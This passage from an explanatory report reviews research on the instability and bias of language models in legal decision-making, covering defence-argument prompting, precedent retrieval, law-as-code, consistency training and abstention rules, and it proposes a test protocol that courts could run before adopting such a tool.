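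Jeong and Lee then added a second prompt at each stage, in which the same model argued for the defence before deciding again. The next table shows the effect on 3,412 real Korean judgments.

| Model | Innocent people convicted: without defence step | With it | Guilty people acquitted: without defence step | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
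| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |

If a model gave verdicts at random, its rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal would add up to 100%. Qwen's add up to 94% without the defence step, so it was barely using the evidence. With the step, they add up to 48%, which means Qwen became more accurate, not just more likely to acquit. But the step made Llama convict more innocent people, and it only lowered GPT-4.1 mini's wrongful conviction rate from 60% to 58%. Jeong and Lee did not test whether the step makes models treat groups of defendants more equally.

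### Showing the model similar cases

Many legal research tools search a database and add the results to the prompt, a method called retrieval. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a survey, reports that retrieving similar past cases makes models' predictions of court judgments more accurate, but that poorly matched or faulty cases hurt smaller models' performance. Accuracy means agreement with past court judgments, so this finding provides little evidence about fairness.

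In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how past cases influence a model, using refund and compensation requests instead of court cases. They chose 65 requests on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave varying answers and showed it three near-copies of each as past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points. But when the past cases carried no decisions, strong facts in them lowered the approval rate by 26 points compared with weak facts, perhaps because the new request looked poor beside them.

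Retrieval could therefore make a model more consistent with earlier decisions while also repeating their biases. If past judges gave longer sentences to people from a certain neighbourhood, a search that matches cases by neighbourhood would add those decisions to the prompt. The effect in court would probably be smaller than 42 points, since real precedents are rarely near-copies. The effect was only 9 points when the past cases came from a different request under the same policy.

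Wrong decisions in the database also affect the model's answers. When the researchers reversed a random quarter of the stored decisions, the answers shifted 18 points toward the errors. Having a model decide each past case again before the case was shown removed most of that shift. But the checking model also made errors, and the improvement fell short of the researchers' target on the measure they had chosen in advance.

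### Writing the law as a program

A conventional program always gives the same output for the same input, so it eliminates instability once a court has entered the facts. However, it is difficult to write correctly. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used GPT-5.1 to turn Dutch environmental law into decision rules and compared them with the official rules that tell citizens whether they need a permit. Even when GPT-5.1 was given the correct questions and possible answers, its rules matched the official ones in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios.

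GPT-5.1 wrote each set of rules five times, with a different example in the prompt each time. Its best attempt matched the official rules perfectly for a third of the programs and at least 90% of the time for half of them. The inconsistency arose in drafting the rules rather than in deciding individual cases, so a lawyer can at least look for it once instead of in every case.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) presents a way to find differences in how models interpret the same law. Nine models each wrote ten provisions of EU law as logical rules, and software searched for combinations of facts on which two versions of a provision gave different results. About half of the 304 comparable pairs differed on at least one case. A model then turned selected differences into 148 short scenarios for a lawyer to decide. In one, a company sells police a system that infers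 people's race from their faces. Four of the models' versions of the EU AI Act's list of banned practices prohibited this and four allowed it, a split that also appears in published commentary on the Act.

Comparing the versions cannot reveal an error that they all share. Someone must also decide questions such as whether a threat was imminent before a program can apply the rule. If a language model answers these questions, its instability and bias affect the program's inputs. Neither experiment tested whether the programs treated groups differently.

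### Training for consistent answers

Training changes the model itself. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small Llama model to answer men and women alike. Group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the best ones. The method judges each answer against others in the same group:

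advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If three answers earn rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their advantages are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. Two further terms limit how much each update can change the model and how far the model can drift from its original version.

Prabhune and colleagues grouped answers to questions that differed only in the user's gender. Their reward combined the richness of an answer with how closely the male and female versions matched:

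reward = α × richness + β × (1 − scaled gap in richness), with α + β = 1

Richness was measured as Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text uses a wider and more even mix of symbols. Entropy is a poor measure of whether two answers agree. For example, "the landlord wins and the tenant loses" has the same entropy as "the tenant wins and the landlord loses", because both contain the same words.

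The training questions concerned jobs and investments, not court cases. Before training, average entropy on job questions was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women, and afterwards it was 4.56 for both. Neither the original gap on job questions (p = 0.07) nor the one on investment questions (p = 0.16) was statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that the training reduces bias, even on those topics.

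A court version would need a reward based on the outcome, such as the difference in months between the two sentences in pairs like those of Hu and colleagues. It would also need to reward the model for responding to facts that should matter.

### Showing disagreement or declining to answer

A tool can leave the model unchanged and show the judge how the runs split, along with the best draft for each side.

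Alternatively, the tool could withhold its recommendation when the runs disagree too much. Suppose it answers only if at least 18 of 20 runs agree. It would then decline to answer about 96% of the time on a question where single runs split 70% to 30%, and about 8% of the time on one where they split 95% to 5%.

A stricter rule, such as requiring unanimity, could leave the court with almost no answers. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in 500 criminal cases written to be contestable. Each case received 960 verdicts across different models and juror profiles, with and without a statement from the defendant. On average, the most common charge in a case received 64.5% of the verdicts, and only three cases produced a unanimous result.

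Withholding a model's uncertain answers does little to reduce bias if the model is confident in its biased answers. In tests by Pan and colleagues, the two versions of a case often received nearly opposite probabilities after reasoning. Where reasoning had created a difference between the versions, their probabilities were 84 percentage points apart on average, compared with 2 points without reasoning. A tool that withheld only low-confidence answers would still show most of these biased answers.

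The rule can also create a new inequality. If the model is less stable on files that quote a dialect, the people in those cases will receive fewer recommendations and may wait longer for a decision. A court should therefore count how often the tool gives no recommendation in each group's cases.

### A test before adoption

A court should test the complete tool, with the prompt, database, settings and remedies the court will use. The test could start with about 600 closed files of one type, such as burglary, drawn at random from the court's own records. Unpublished judgments are best, because published ones may be in the model's training data.

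Before anyone runs the model, a panel of local lawyers lists which facts must affect the outcome and which must not. Staff then prepare altered versions of each file. Some change an extra-legal fact, either by stating it directly or by implying it through a name or manner of speech. Others swap the order of the arguments or reword the question. One version changes only a trivial detail, and another changes a relevant fact, such as a previous conviction.

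The test takes about 7,200 runs, including eight altered versions of each file and ten runs each for 100 of the pairs to measure the noise floor.

| What to check | Measure | Decision for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | How often two runs of the same file give different outcomes, and by how many months | How much may luck affect a sentence? |
| Bias | Average difference between paired versions, with a 95% interval | What average difference is tolerable, if any? |
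| Imbalanced inaccuracy | Average error for each group, with sentences that are too long and too short counted separately | Whose decisions are a fair reference, and which errors are worse? |
| Response to relevant facts | Share of pairs in which the outcome moves in the right direction | Which facts must change the outcome? |
| Declined answers | Share of files without a recommendation, for each group | How unequal may this share be? |

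The number of files needed depends on how precise the answer must be. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of six months, and the court wants to know the average difference to within half a month, it needs (1.96 × 6 / 0.5)², or about 553 pairs. A pilot with 50 files would give a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Statistics cannot determine how much bias is acceptable. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran 12 bias tests on models that judge text, and counted a bias only if the rate of changed verdicts exceeded chance by a set margin. The median language model from 2026 had six biases with a margin of 2 percentage points and three with a margin of 10. Because the margin largely determines whether a tool passes, a body accountable for the court's decisions, rather than the vendor, should set it and publish it before seeing the results.

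If the tool fails, the court can add a remedy, retest on the same files, and count how many pairs the remedy fixes and how many it breaks. In the test by Pan and colleagues, reasoning fixed 143 of Qwen3's COMPAS pairs but broke 344.

The court should also set some files aside for a final check. Walia and colleagues cut the share of narratives with a missed detail, including locations, from 30.0% to 6.7% by correcting errors they found in their test reports. They note that the second figure may be too low because it comes from the same reports. Any change to the model, prompt or database can alter the results, so the court should repeat the test after each one.
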